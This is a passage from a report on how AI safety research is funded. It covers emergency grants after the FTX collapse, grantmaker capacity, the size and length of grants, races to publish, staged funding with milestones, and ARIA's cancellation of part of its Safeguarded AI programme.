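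The fear of repayment shortens an organisation's runway even if nobody ever makes a claim. If a group with $300,000 and a 12-month runway sets aside $200,000 in case it has to return the money, it can operate for only four months.

Other funders offered emergency money. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited grantees affected by FTX's collapse to apply, but said it would judge them by its usual standard. It also welcomed applications from people who had received FTX money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors, though it was unsure whether the law might prevent them from returning it. It said it would try to answer urgent requests quickly.

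At the same time, Open Philanthropy paused most of its other new grants for reducing long-term risks and stopped evaluating most new applications. It honoured existing commitments and still considered urgent requests, especially small ones. The collapse of one funder therefore delayed decisions for groups that had never taken its money. Because the field has so few large funders, an organisation that loses one has to apply to another just when others are doing the same.

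Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered grants of less than $10,000 to people who had been counting on the Future Fund. The application form took under ten minutes, and the money came from Nonlinear's own staff and other private donors. A grant that size could pay someone's rent for a few months but couldn't replace an organisation's budget.

Open Philanthropy later reported that it had recommended $753,162, not counting its grants to affected organisations, to help individual Future Fund grantees move to other work. This shows that some people needed help to make that move, but not how many would otherwise have stayed in AI safety. These sources document the unpaid promises and the emergency grants, but they don't measure how many projects stopped or how much research the field lost.

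### Apart Research's appeal

A funding crisis can also develop while all the funders are still operating. In 2025 Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short research events and helps newcomers become AI safety researchers, appealed to the public for money because its remaining funds would not last long. That explanation comes mainly from Apart itself.

Apart said its general budget depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF. It had expected LTFF to renew its support because Apart had done better than planned with the previous grant. LTFF turned it down, Apart said, because the fund was short of money and the request was too large. Apart also complained that funders replied late and that it had limited contact with Open Philanthropy.

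Apart also blamed some of its own choices. It had budgeted on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and it had treated good past results as a sign that the next grant would come. It also could have made its appeal earlier, though it considered this a minor mistake.

Apart was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress funders' slow replies over any doubts they had about its work, and we can't tell from its account how much the delays mattered. Apart also said that some foundations outside AI safety take a year to answer and give no feedback.

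Apart could raise money for specific research projects fairly easily, but that money wouldn't pay for the organisation as a whole. A group can therefore have plenty of money in the bank and still be unable to pay staff whose work falls outside its funded projects. Apart also estimated that winning over donors from outside the field usually takes two years. If so, a group with 12 months of funding left would run out of money well before it could replace a lost funder this way.

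### Why decisions take so long

A small grant can take almost as much work to assess as a large one. If each application took 20 hours, a grantmaker who spent 1,600 hours a year on assessment could review 80. If all 80 were approved, the grantmaker would give away $1.6 million in grants of $20,000 or $160 million in grants of $2 million. At $75 an hour, assessment would cost 7.5 per cent of each small grant but less than 0.1 per cent of each large one.

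A funder with plenty of money but few staff therefore has a reason to make large grants to established organisations. Large grants need more scrutiny than small ones, so the real difference is smaller than in this example. But LTFF, which handled many small requests, relied on managers who mostly assessed applications alongside demanding full-time jobs. Independent researchers and new groups depend on such funds, so they are likely to feel a shortage of grantmakers first.

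Some programmes limit the number of proposals they review by not taking open applications. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says that the AI safety research nonprofit considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. Open Philanthropy supplied the $12 million for these grants. Nomination saves time for the funder and for people who would have had little chance of funding. But it leaves out anyone the nominators don't know, including people with unfamiliar ideas, so it can narrow the range of risks the field examines. FAR.AI said it planned to open public calls for proposals.

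Public agencies can run short of staff too. According to Powers Health's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026), one NIH institute warned that it might leave up to $500 million unspent because it had too few people to process grants. A government spokesperson attributed the delays partly to an earlier shutdown, said timing had returned to normal, and promised that NIH would commit all its money. Michael Lauer, who used to lead NIH's external grantmaking, complained that scientists were rewriting applications when they could have been doing research.

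Applications take up researchers' time even when the funder decides promptly. If each of the 800 or so applications to the Alignment Project had taken one person a week, the total would have been about 17 working years. More than 90 per cent of that time would have gone into proposals that received no money. Some of that work might still have been useful, because planning can improve a project and applicants can send the same proposal to other funders.

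### Faster programmes

The best-known attempt to speed up research grants is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the businessman Patrick Collison and others started in April 2020 to pay for research on Covid-19. It used a short application form and aimed to decide within 48 hours. When the organisers surveyed recipients, most of those who answered said their project would not have happened without the grant. That is encouraging, but gratitude may have influenced their answers, and the survey couldn't show what rejected applicants went on to do. The pandemic also made the value of speed unusually obvious.

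Nonlinear modelled its emergency grants on this programme. SFF uses a different method, speculation grants, which let selected individuals recommend money for an applicant before the main round. The applicant needn't wait for SFF's recommenders to compare all the applicants, and the main round can still consider the same group for a larger sum.

Other funders now state how long applicants will wait. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The foundation expected the first application to take less than an hour for someone who already had an idea. It assessed applications as they arrived, with a deadline of 23 October 2026, and promised a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. If it keeps to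 those times, it will decide on grants of up to $2 million faster than UK AISI's timetable allows for grants of £200,000 or less.

Funders help applicants by stating when they will decide, even if the wait isn't especially short. An organisation that knows it will have an answer in eight weeks can decide whether to extend a contract or warn its staff, but without a date it may have to do both.

### Does informal selection make worse choices?

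Fast programmes use short forms and few decision-makers, so they could miss serious flaws or favour people the grantmakers already know. One advocacy group closed in 2025, after several AI safety funders had declined to support it. Its head argued that these funders relied on informal judgement and rarely told applicants how they had weighed their proposals. Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI governance grants but assessed applications "holistically". At LTFF, a lead assessor scored each application from −5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own scores. The fund approved applications whose average score passed a threshold, but it had no common list of what earned a point.

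He wanted funders to write down their criteria, weight them and score every proposal against them. He had helped run public grants for homelessness services this way for five years, with independent judges and published scores. Grantmakers could still overrule the total score if they explained why. He had a personal stake in the dispute, but his argument doesn't depend on whether his own group deserved money.

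One grantmaker said that applicants would aim for whatever the funder counted. If a funder scored advocacy groups on their meetings with congressional staff, for example, the groups might arrange hundreds of useless meetings. This is the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where people neglect the part of a job that nobody measures. An LTFF manager said the fund deliberately brought together people with different principles. Another grantmaker had hoped to estimate how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe per dollar, but came to think such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement.

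The comparison with homelessness services is weak in one respect, because a funder can check whether people have somewhere to sleep, while the critic himself accepted that AI governance offers very little feedback on which projects work. Detailed scores could make decisions more consistent without making them more accurate. They would still show applicants what the funder wanted and let outsiders see when it departed from its own criteria.

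Formal selection doesn't have to be slow. A funder can write its criteria before it opens a call, and the Challenge Fund's two formal stages are meant to take at most ten weeks. Apart, however, complained of both late replies and shallow reviews. The wait may depend more on the number of grantmaking staff and applications than on whether the funder relies on written scores or an expert's judgement.

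Whether extra scrutiny is worth the delay depends on how much it improves the choice of projects and how quickly the research loses value. Suppose a fast process picks five useful projects out of ten, while a slower one picks six but pays them five months later. The slower process is better only if the delay reduces each project's value by less than a sixth. That delay might remove nearly all the value of studying a model due for release in three months, but very little of the value of a mathematical theory of why models misbehave.

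For a project already under way, the funder must also consider how waiting affects the team. Tham warns that when an agency delays a renewal in case better proposals arrive later in the year, the disruption may outweigh the benefit of a better choice, especially if the agency's measures of quality are imperfect. That risk is greatest for a group with a single grant, whose staff may have found other jobs by the time the funder decides.

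## Do larger, longer and freer grants change how research is done?

Funders often expect a generous grant to make researchers bolder as well as more secure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US foundation that pays leading biologists to work in their own university laboratories, lengthened its awards from five years to seven for this reason. The idea has support from Manso's theory that early failure should be tolerated and late success rewarded. But the two main studies of working scientists differ on how much the size and length of a grant matter.

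### The Howard Hughes comparison

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similar biologists who relied on NIH grants. HHMI chooses a person and lets them change direction without asking permission. At the time, its first appointment lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and a scientist who lost the appointment got about two more years of funding to wind down. NIH's standard grant pays for a project the scientist described in advance. At renewal, reviewers look for the promised results, so a laboratory whose idea fails can lose its funding.

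Because HHMI picks people who are already successful, the researchers compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, rather than with ordinary NIH grantees. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to prize winners who looked like probable appointees. Then they compared how much each group's output changed. For example, if HHMI investigators went from four papers a year to seven, and similar prize winners went from four to six, the estimated effect would be one paper a year.

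HHMI investigators published 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent for citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper. The subjects of their papers changed too, which suggests that they were exploring new topics.

Selection may explain part of this result. HHMI's panels may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show, and scientists close to a breakthrough would have done better than their peers even without the award. The flops are only moderate evidence against selection as the whole explanation, because the investigators published 39 per cent more papers in total and the share that flopped hardly changed. That share should have fallen if the scientists had simply got better, so the figures still fit a riskier style of work.

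HHMI investigators had more money for longer, with fewer conditions and a prestigious title, so the comparison also can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Testing size and length separately

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separated the effects of grant size and length by surveying 4,175 professors at about 150 large US research institutions. They asked each professor to imagine unexpectedly receiving a grant to spend on any research they liked, with the amount set at random between $100,000 and $2 million and the length between two and ten years. The professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

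The table converts the published estimates into the effect of doubling the grant's length or amount, in percentage points.

| Change | Professors who chose it | Effect of double the length | Effect of double the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Move in new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
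| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these ten effects are clearly different from zero after the researchers correct for testing all ten. Professors with longer grants were less likely to choose working faster, and so were professors with larger grants, who were also more likely to expand what they were already doing. Myers and Tham infer from the first two results that much of the racing in science is for resources.

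Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Doubling a grant's length raised their chance of choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more than it did for professors without tenure. A professor whose tenure decision is three years away may gain little from a six-year grant.

Neither grant size nor length had a clear effect on how often professors chose accuracy, the option closest to thoroughness. Myers and Tham conclude that researchers neglect accuracy because it brings them few rewards, not because they lack money. But every professor had to choose exactly two changes, so the figures would not show a plan to check results a little more carefully if the professor cared more about two other changes.

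The changes in grant size and length that funders usually consider have little effect on researchers' strategies. Myers and Tham calculate that making a grant 15 to 30 per cent larger or longer would change the chance that a researcher chooses a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the professors compared a shorter grant with a longer one and stated how much money would make the two equally attractive. Myers and Tham summarised the answers with the formula

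value = A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where A is the amount, D is the length in years, and γ (gamma) is the weight that researchers give to money. They estimated γ at about 0.77. By this formula, $1 million over three years is worth as much to the average researcher as about $810,000 over six, so doubling the time makes up for losing only a fifth of the money.

Researchers who disliked risk, needed little equipment or found it hard to raise money elsewhere gave more weight to a grant's length in their answers. A funder that offers long but modest grants to encourage bold research might therefore attract the more cautious applicants. Myers and Tham think a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects how recipients work.

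The weakness of this study is that nobody received any money, and people may misjudge what they would do with a windfall. About 3 per cent of the professors the researchers contacted completed the survey, though respondents and non-respondents had similar publication and grant records.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. HHMI appoints scientists who have secure jobs or will soon get them, and in the survey, too, longer grants encouraged risk among professors with tenure. All the hypothetical grants let professors choose their projects, so the survey could not measure the effect of that freedom, which is one of the main differences between HHMI and NIH. The survey also left out how a funder would treat failure at renewal. These conditions may have contributed more to the HHMI results than grant size or length did.

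The two studies' findings differ on whether more money leads researchers in new directions. HHMI investigators, who had more money, changed topics more often, while professors offered larger hypothetical grants tended to expand their existing work. The difference might be due to how HHMI selects investigators or to the other terms of its funding, but neither study can establish this.

For AI safety, the survey's result on tenure may matter most. A researcher on a one-year contract at a nonprofit has less job security than an untenured professor, so a longer project grant to the employer may not make that researcher bolder unless it also lengthens the contract.

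### Races to publish first

Researchers also hurry because rivals may publish first. Suppose a team could publish now and earn 70 units of credit, or spend two more months on checks and earn 80, but would get only 40 if a rival published in the meantime. Waiting earns more credit on average only if the chance of being beaten is below 25 per cent.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this reasoning in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists deposit these structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one for quality. One score, the refinement resolution, is the smallest spacing in the protein crystal that the experiment could detect. Others measure how well the proposed structure fits the experimental data. These scores reflect how well a team did the work, whereas citations also depend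 on the topic's importance and the scientist's fame.

The researchers estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

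Controlling for complexity changed the results little, which suggests that the link between high potential and low quality doesn't arise only because important proteins are harder to study. Stronger evidence comes from structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded and have the task of depositing a wide variety of structures. They care less about being first, and only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent of other scientists' structures. The link was weaker in these groups. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who read that their project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

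Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at a typical cost of $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on this repeated work since 1971, equivalent to 19,000 to 55,000 experiments. The range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under other cost assumptions.

The penalty for coming second is smaller than the word "scooped" implies. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish it, though the winners received more attention. Funders could further reduce the pressure to be first by valuing careful second results when they assess applicants.

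AI safety researchers also compete to publish first, but they have no measure like refinement resolution to show what they lose by hurrying. A later correction may also be less useful than in structural biology. If a developer relies on a hasty result when it releases a model, people will already be using the model by the time another team finds the mistake. However, a rough result that is available before the release may be more useful than a careful one that comes afterwards.

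### What happens when funding rises suddenly

The US Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year, and then let inflation erode it. During the boom, universities built laboratories and trained more scientists, who later needed grants of their own. The share of applications that NIH funded fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to 20 per cent in 2006. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, who studied the doubling, argued for steadier growth, partly because the slowdown hurt young researchers most.

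Long grants make such a slowdown worse. Suppose a funder spends $40 million a year on four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year. It has 40 grants running, and every year 10 end and 10 begin. If its budget jumps to $80 million and stays there, it can start 50 grants in the first year but only 10 in each of the next three, because existing grants take up the rest of the budget. In the fifth year those 50 grants end together, and their holders must compete with everyone the boom attracted. NIH's budget rose over five years, so its swings were gentler than in this example.

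The funder could avoid the swings by starting 20 grants every year. But it would then leave $60 million unspent over the first three years, which is hard to justify if it believes the work is urgent.

More money also doesn't quickly change what scientists study. In an earlier study of NIH calls for research on chosen topics, Myers found that it took a lot of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly.

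### The 2025 call and the Anthropic pledges

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if there were enough good applications. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects would usually last six months to two years. The foundation described the call as partly an experiment to learn about demand for funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

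In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy marked its favourite topics with a star and set a high bar for others, including "new moonshots" for aligning AI far more capable than people. It acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators already knew. A call can therefore offer generous funding and still discourage the most exploratory proposals.

Open Philanthropy first aimed to decide within about two months of an application. In a later version of its call, it counted the two months from the full proposal. It also warned late applicants that replies could be slow because most of the staff had moved on to other stages of the project.

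A much larger sum may come from the founders and staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In January 2026 Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026), which would make the combined pledge worth about $21 billion. That estimate did not reflect talks that valued the company at $350 billion, up from $183 billion. By June the valuation was $965 billion (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). If the founders' wealth had grown in proportion from the $183 billion valuation, the pledge would be worth more than $100 billion on paper, though shares issued to new investors will have reduced this.

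Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company is matching those donations, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Donors can spend little of this until the shares are sold. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that an offer in February let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth for the first time. Transformer expected a stock-market listing within a year to allow more sales.

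The founders' pledge doesn't reserve money for any particular cause, so how much will reach AI safety is unknown. Amodei presented the pledge in an essay that warned about extreme concentrations of wealth, and his examples of successful philanthropy came from global health. People who become rich may also give less than they intended, or give later.

Even a small share of this money would be large for the field. If the founders gave away 5 per cent of the $21 billion each year and a tenth of those donations went to AI safety, the field would gain about $100 million a year. If half of the donations did, it would gain over $500 million a year, nearly as much as all the funders on Manifund's map gave in 2025. The money would depend on one company's share price, so a fall could reduce many donors' budgets at once.

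### Are money, people or supervisors in short supply?

People in the field disagree about what more money would achieve. If organisations have good projects and suitable staff but can't pay for them, new grants should produce more research quickly. If there are too few trained researchers, the money may raise salaries or move people from one group to another. If there are too few experienced people to guide newcomers, the field could hire many more researchers and still produce little good work for several years.

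The evidence is mixed on whether money or the supply of good proposals limits AI safety research. OpenAI said its money let the Alignment Project support more projects that had already passed review, so funding was the limit at least in that case. Open Philanthropy was willing to go well beyond $40 million in 2025 if the applications were good enough. Both may be right about their own programmes, since each funder sets its own standard and prefers certain topics. High rejection rates don't settle the question, because they could mean that money is short or that many proposals are weak.

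The number of supervisors limits how fast a field can grow, because training new ones takes time. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who can lead a project, and each can train three newcomers over three years. The field can train 300 people at a time, however much money it has. If a third of them become leaders, it will have 200 leaders after three years. But if AI companies hire half of the original leaders and those people stop training outsiders, only 150 newcomers can start. Higher pay at nonprofits might keep some leaders from leaving, so a lack of money can be part of the reason supervisors are scarce.

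Myers and Tham found a possible sign of such limits in universities. Professors who imagined larger grants planned to spend a larger share on their own salary and training, and a smaller share on other people's salaries. Myers and Tham couldn't tell whether this was because good staff were hard to find or because the professors most needed more of their own time.

Grantmakers are scarce too. By one unsourced estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Much of a sudden inflow of money would therefore probably go to established groups, which can often start work soonest. But if these groups respond like the professors in the survey, they will spend much of the money expanding existing projects, and risks that nobody is studying may remain neglected.

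Donors could therefore pay for supervision and grantmaking before funding many new projects. A grant that pays an experienced researcher to spend a year training four people may produce few papers that year, but it increases the research that later grants can fund. Donors who expect dangerous AI within two or three years have more reason to fund people who can start research now.

### Long grants when AI changes within months

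A five-year research plan can quickly become outdated. Open Philanthropy expected several record-breaking models in 2025, perhaps weeks or months apart, and said the range of tasks AI could do at human level was growing every few months. A method for monitoring one kind of model may not work on the next. By the third year, the terms of a grant might require a team to finish a study that no longer matters.

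But in a footnote to the same call, Open Philanthropy noted that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to yield useful techniques. It thought such research could still help if AI progressed slowly or society chose to slow it down. If progress stayed fast, AI assistants might finish the work sooner, and today's research could make those assistants more reliable.

The objection is strongest when a grant commits researchers to a fixed plan. HHMI, by contrast, funds a person for years and lets the plan change. Suppose a safety topic has a 30 per cent chance each year of ceasing to matter. A team tied to that topic for five years would do about 2.8 years of useful work on average. A team free to switch topics would do about 4.4, even if each switch took six months. With five one-year grants, the team could switch just as freely, but if each of the four renewals took two months,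 the average would fall to about 3.7.

This assumes the team notices when its topic stops mattering and is willing to leave it. Researchers with guaranteed money may instead continue with work they enjoy, and a funder that can't observe their effort may not find out for years. HHMI reduced this risk by choosing people with long records of success. Many AI safety applicants have no such record, and many individual grants pay a salary for only six to twelve months.

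*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) also recommends that funders commit in stages to make productive use of grants. A funder might guarantee two years and decide at the end of each year whether to add another. If it decided to stop, the staff would still have a year's pay while they looked for other work. The funder could stop funding an unproductive topic sooner than under a five-year grant, and the team could avoid the sudden gaps in funding that drove people out of NIH laboratories.

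However, the yearly renewal decision could bring back the pressure for quick results if the funder renews only after early success. The funder could instead consider whether the research question still matters and what the team has learned, including from failed experiments. Judging this requires a grantmaker who understands the research, so long and flexible grants also depend on the supply of experienced grantmakers.

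## Do milestones and payment by results help or narrow the work?

A funder that commits in stages pays for the first part of a project, then uses what the researchers have learned to decide whether to pay for the rest. The first payment therefore buys both research and information about whether more research is worth funding.

### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a funder is considering a project that costs £1 million, including £200,000 for the first stage. The funder thinks the idea has a 40 per cent chance of working. The results will be worth £2 million to the funder if it works and nothing if it fails. Paying the whole £1 million in advance would lose £200,000 on average, because 40 per cent of £2 million is £800,000.

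The funder could instead pay £200,000 to find out whether the idea works, and stop if it doesn't. It would then spend the remaining £800,000 only 40 per cent of the time. The average cost falls to £520,000 and the average net gain is £280,000, so the option to stop makes the project worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be.

A real first stage is less conclusive, because a good method may be slow to show results and a bad one may do well in an early test. In the third row of the table, the funder stops one good project in five and continues one bad project in five. The fourth row adds £50,000 for writing and reading reports.

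| Arrangement | Average value of results | Average cost | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the full £1 million in advance | £800,000 | £1,000,000 | −£200,000 |
| Two stages, no mistakes | £800,000 | £520,000 | +£280,000 |
| Two stages, one in five misjudged | £640,000 | £552,000 | +£88,000 |
| The same, with reporting costs | £640,000 | £602,000 | +£38,000 |

That last gain is fragile. If the funder stopped three good projects in ten instead of two, it would lose £10,000 on average.

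Easy targets do more damage. Researchers who propose their own milestones, and lose their funding if they miss one, have a reason to choose targets they are sure to reach. If every project passes, the funder pays for all of them and for the reports, and loses £250,000 on average. Researchers may also choose projects that are less likely to fail. The threat of early termination seemed to encourage this in the lemonade-stand experiment.

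Stages are less useful when the funder already has good reason to trust a project. If the chance of success were 80 per cent, paying the full million in advance would gain £600,000 on average. Paying in two stages, with the same mistakes and reporting costs, would gain £486,000.

### Small first grants to energy companies

The US Department of Energy funds small companies in two stages through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The first grant pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Companies that make progress can apply for a much larger second grant.

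Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies just above and just below the department's cut-off for grants. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many will receive money, so the two groups should be very similar. An earlier version of the study, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that winning a first-stage grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent.

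In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, Howell (2019) also measured company growth and compared the two stages. She measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum grant in 2013 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Citation-weighted patents | About 2.5 times as many | About twice as many |
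| Employees | 19% more | No clear effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | No clear effect |
| Comparison | Companies just above and below the cut-off | Winners and losers, without using their ranks |

The size of the effect on patents depends on the statistical method. Under an alternative method, each stage raised the patent measure by about 30 per cent, but the first stage still achieved far more per dollar. In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 first-stage grants and $112 million on 111 second-stage grants. Howell calculates that moving all the second-stage money to the first stage would have funded about 750 more companies and multiplied the programme's effect on patents by about 2.5.

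Howell doesn't recommend doing so. The prospect of a second grant attracts companies to the first stage, and later work may produce something to sell instead of more patents. The second-stage estimates are also less reliable, because most competitions had too few applicants for her to compare companies near a cut-off. If the department picked the better companies, her figures overstate the second grant's effect.

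The programme also shows how stages can drive away good projects. Among first-stage winners, 37 per cent never applied for the second stage. Some had changed their plans or found that their idea didn't work, but others had attracted private investors. Of the companies that raised venture capital within two years of the first grant, 55 per cent didn't apply. A company becomes ineligible if an outside investor owns more than half of it, and some grantees told Howell that applying and reporting were too much work once they had other money.

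No company in the study received the full sum at the start, so Howell's results can't show whether two stages work better than one large grant. They do show that a small first grant can matter a great deal to a young company. The grant's effect on patents shrank by a fifth with each earlier award the company had won from the department's programme. The comparison with AI safety is loose, because few safety nonprofits can raise venture capital and patents are a poor measure of safer AI. But the results support reserving some small grants for newcomers.

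### Managers who can change the plan

A funder can also change a project instead of continuing or stopping it. ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology, lets its programme directors alter a project's targets, budget and timetable during the work. ARPA-E copied much of this approach from DARPA. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies as central to the "ARPA model" the directors' authority to design programmes, choose projects and actively manage them.

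The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* assesses the agency using project data from its first six years. ARPA-E and each team agree on technical milestones before work starts, and the team reports every quarter. The director then rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover.

When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why and what the team has learned. The director may lower, postpone or remove a target that was too ambitious, and may make later targets harder if the team reached one easily. This helps with the problem of safe targets, since a team that promised too little in its application may face a more demanding plan a few months later.

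The National Academies note that US law requires ARPA-E's program directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, but the directors more often changed the plan. ARPA-E ended only 25 of the 440 completed projects early, or about 6 per cent, although 39 per cent had at least one quarter rated red. Directors added or removed milestones in at least 45 per cent of projects. On average, a project received an extra half year and $0.2 million on top of an initial award of about $2.3 million.

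About a third of red ratings had improved by the next quarter, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row. Stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended some that later finished. But some of the improvement may have come from easier targets, and the National Academies couldn't separate this from real progress.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E changed projects' timelines and budgets more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money also produced fewer short-term results than other projects that ended up the same size. This suggests that ARPA-E's programme directors could recognise weak projects. However, the cuts may themselves have disrupted the work, and nobody can observe what those teams would have achieved without them.

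A funder that can intervene later may also be able to take more risk at the start. In a separate study of how ARPA-E selects projects, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tended to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, without a significant loss of short-term performance. This fits the worked example, in which the funder should support the doubtful project only if it can stop funding it later.

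This evidence doesn't compare actively managed projects with similar ones that ARPA-E funded and then left alone, so it can't show that active management produces better research. It also comes from an agency that employs technical specialists to question each team every quarter. An AI safety funder with a few overworked grantmakers could require the same quarterly reports without being able to judge why a team had missed its target.

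### Paying for publications

Some funders pay for countable results without managing the research. Australia, for example, distributed part of its university research funding based on how much each university published, with little regard for quality. *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications* (Linda Butler, 2003) examined national publication trends and compared two universities that managed research differently.

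Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of scientific journals, rose by 25 per cent in a decade. But Australia fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993 in a ranking of 11 wealthy countries by how often other researchers cited their papers. Butler concluded that universities had responded to the funding formula by publishing more papers of lower impact. The multitask model predicts this response when a funder rewards quantity and ignores quality.

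*Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?* (Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues, 2017) disputes the second half of Butler's finding. It repeated her analysis over a longer period and concluded that the quality of Australian research had risen too. National trends are weak evidence either way, because universities faced many other changes at the same time. Australia did publish more, but Butler's study doesn't firmly establish that counting papers lowered their quality.

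### Milestones in AI safety grants

AI safety funders use milestones in both large and small grants. Under the Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), grants typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, and the institute usually paid in one lump sum. For larger, multi-year projects, it could pay in tranches, releasing each only after the team had completed and reported on the previous milestones. Grantees also had to report twice a year on their spending and their progress against the agreed plan.

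Paying only the largest grants in tranches makes sense, since a report takes about as much work to write for a small project as for a large one. But Foresight encouraged speculative, high-risk projects while also giving priority to those that could show concrete milestones within one to three years. An applicant with an uncertain idea may therefore include in the plan only the parts most likely to succeed.

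Finishing one stage also doesn't guarantee that the funder will still want to fund the next. Foresight Institute later announced on its *Secure AI Grant* page that it was shifting the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects that quarter. This concerned new applications, but a group that had planned to follow a successful small grant with a larger one would have had to find another funder.

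UK AISI requires Challenge Fund researchers to submit monthly milestone reports, which use a larger share of a small grant than of a large one. If each report took £400 of staff time, ten would use 8 per cent of a £50,000 grant but 2 per cent of a £200,000 one. Researchers must also attend regular progress meetings and report against financial and other measures. The published terms make payment conditional on submitting the report, not on a successful experiment, though individual grant agreements may add further terms.

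### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest example of staged funding in AI safety is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives its programme directors freedom similar to ARPA-E's. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to use powerful AI to design systems for tasks such as running an electricity grid, with mathematical guarantees that they would behave safely.

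The programme had three parts, covering software tools, machine learning and practical applications. ARIA set out its plan for the machine learning part in two calls for proposals, both titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), in April and June. Up to five teams would first share £1 million and spend three and a half months developing full proposals. A single nonprofit would then receive £18 million for two years of work. ARIA said the first stage would reduce the risk of the large award, and it reserved the right to fund nobody.

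The winner was to report every quarter and work towards technical milestones, which applicants would propose and ARIA would finalise with the winning team at the start of the project. ARIA asked applicants to list many research directions and said they would want to drop most of them as they learned what worked. It also asked them to predict how their measures of success would change as AI in general improved. This would have helped ARIA distinguish a team's own achievements from progress that would have happened anyway.

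ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that advanced AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop would soon exist without ARIA's help. He told colleagues he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and the agency's technology chief suggested stopping the selection immediately. The chief executive agreed.

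ARIA later cancelled the second stage of the applications part too, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It had planned to narrow the field to between two and four areas in July 2026 and develop a full product in each. The agency said AI progress had disproved its assumption that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and that cybersecurity was now the most urgent use for its tools. It let the existing first-stage projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

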